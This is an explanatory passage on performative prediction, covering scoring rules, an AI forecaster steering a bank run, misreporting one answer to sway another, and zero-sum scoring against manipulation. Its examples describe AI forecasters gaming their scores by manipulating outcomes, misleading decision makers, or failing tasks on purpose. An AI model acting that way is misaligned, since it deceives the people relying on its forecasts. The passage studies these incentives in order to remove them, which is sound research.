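Public forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prediction-market prices are most likely to be self-fulfilling when journalists often cite the market, but treats the size of the effect as an open question.

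Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the published forecast is $r$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(r) = r - \tfrac{3}{2}(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

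A report is *self-consistent* if it still equals the chance of a run after people have read it, so that $f(r)=r$. Honesty means self-consistency when the forecast affects the forecaster's own belief. In the example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The table shows what happens under the Brier score.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
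| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. If it forecasts honestly, it scores equally well by making a run likely or preventing one, because the Brier score rewards predictable events whether they are good or bad. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

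Weaker influence leads to smaller errors. Suppose every 10-point rise in the report makes the event 2 points more likely, and 70% is the only self-consistent report. The report with the best expected score is then about 77%, which gives the event a 71% chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent unless it is at the edge of the range. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

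On yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a limit on how strongly the report affects the event. But every such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a rule might pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

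A developer can also change the training by collecting outcomes under the current model's forecasts, training the model as if those outcomes were fixed, and repeating the process. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on a self-consistent value. In the bank example, a model that starts at 20% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. The starting forecast determines the result, so the training doesn't favor the outcome that is easiest to predict.

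Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes another way to remove that choice. He argues that if several answers are self-consistent, a system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick one. Instead, the system would report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, this set is the range between the event's chance without a forecast and the self-consistent value that repeated updating would reach. If the bank had a 20% chance of a run without any forecast, the system would report "10% to 20%".

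A forecaster influences the outcome most directly when it predicts its own success. An agent trained only on the Brier score could get a perfect score by failing on purpose and reporting a 0% chance of success, much as a model answering an open-ended question could give a certainly false answer and report 0% confidence in it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks with a reward for success as well as a Brier-type reward for its stated confidence. The reward for success removes the reason to fail on purpose, just as a point for a right answer removes the reason to give a false one on open-ended questions.

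Training cut the agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. The agent learned to recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but still had difficulty telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. Its confidence estimates would therefore be less useful for deciding which attempts to stop than the drop in calibration error suggests.

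### Misreporting one answer to make another easier

When a forecaster is rewarded for its total score, it may gain by using one answer to influence the outcome of another question. Suppose one question asks whether a bank will pass a regulator's test, and another asks whether a rival will buy the bank this year. The forecaster believes the bank has a 70% chance of passing, whatever it reports. If it reports 70%, the sale has an even chance, but if it reports 50%, investors lose confidence and the sale becomes 90% likely.

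| Report on the test | Expected score on the test | Expected score on the sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The forecaster does better by misreporting the first answer and answering the second honestly. The incentive grows with the number of questions that one answer affects. If a misreport moves 20 other events from a 50% chance to 60%, each expected score improves by 0.01, but the total improvement of 0.2 outweighs the penalty for a misreport of up to about 45 percentage points.

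Paying a person separately for each question doesn't help, because she still keeps the sum of the payments. A developer has more control over a model. If the model answers each question in its own session, and training reinforces each answer only according to its own score, a better score on the sale question doesn't reinforce a misreport on the test question. If the model answers both questions in one attempt and the reward is the total, training on live events could reinforce the misreport.

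Scoring questions separately doesn't guarantee that the model will consider them separately. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call a forecaster *myopic* if it considers only the accuracy of its current prediction. They think myopia could be the default result of training, but they don't know how to make it more likely. Predictions can't change past events, so a model that would exploit its influence after release can score the same on those events as one that wouldn't. A developer could also accidentally favour models that exploit their influence, for example by releasing several models and keeping the one with the best total score on live questions.

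Separate scoring also doesn't stop a forecast from influencing its own outcome, as in the bank run. One proposal is to hide a small random share of forecasts until the events are over and train only on those. Hudson and Treutlein point out that linked questions can undermine this. Users who can't see an answer may ask the question again in different words, and the visible answer can then affect the event that the hidden forecast predicts.

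### Scoring forecasters against each other

A decision maker can also ask what would happen under each action she might take. Forecasts usually affect events through her response to them, so conditioning them on her action removes much of this influence. But the forecaster can still affect which action she chooses.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. The first has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If it reports only 20% for the first action, she takes the second, and its expected score improves to −0.56 because the result is easier to predict. The false forecast is never scored because she doesn't take the first action.

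Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each forecaster's score, as ELF does. An action that makes the result easier to predict then helps every forecaster equally, so none gains by steering the decision maker toward it. Suppose one forecaster reports 20% for the first action and the other honestly reports 50%. If the decision maker goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, she takes the first. The honest forecaster then expects to gain 0.22 points and the dishonest one to lose the same amount.

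Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes her preferred action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. GRPO does something similar when it scores several attempts at a question on the same outcome, because it subtracts their average score from each attempt's score. The subtraction wouldn't have the same effect if each attempt produced its own outcome, as when an agent predicts its own success.

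Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training deliberately accounted for how forecasts affected the decision. With an ordinary log score, the models became accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

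The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that knows more than the others about a particular action can expect to beat them whenever the decision maker takes it, so it may have a reason to steer her toward that action. Hudson lists differences in information as an open problem, although the simulated forecasters sometimes disagreed and still didn't learn to manipulate.

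Forecasts about actions that nobody takes still get no score, so the incentive to be honest about them is weak. Hudson shows that the decision maker can strengthen this incentive by sometimes choosing at random among the actions she finds acceptable. Her choices are then slightly worse on average, but more of the forecasts have a chance of being scored, and she never has to risk a disastrous action.
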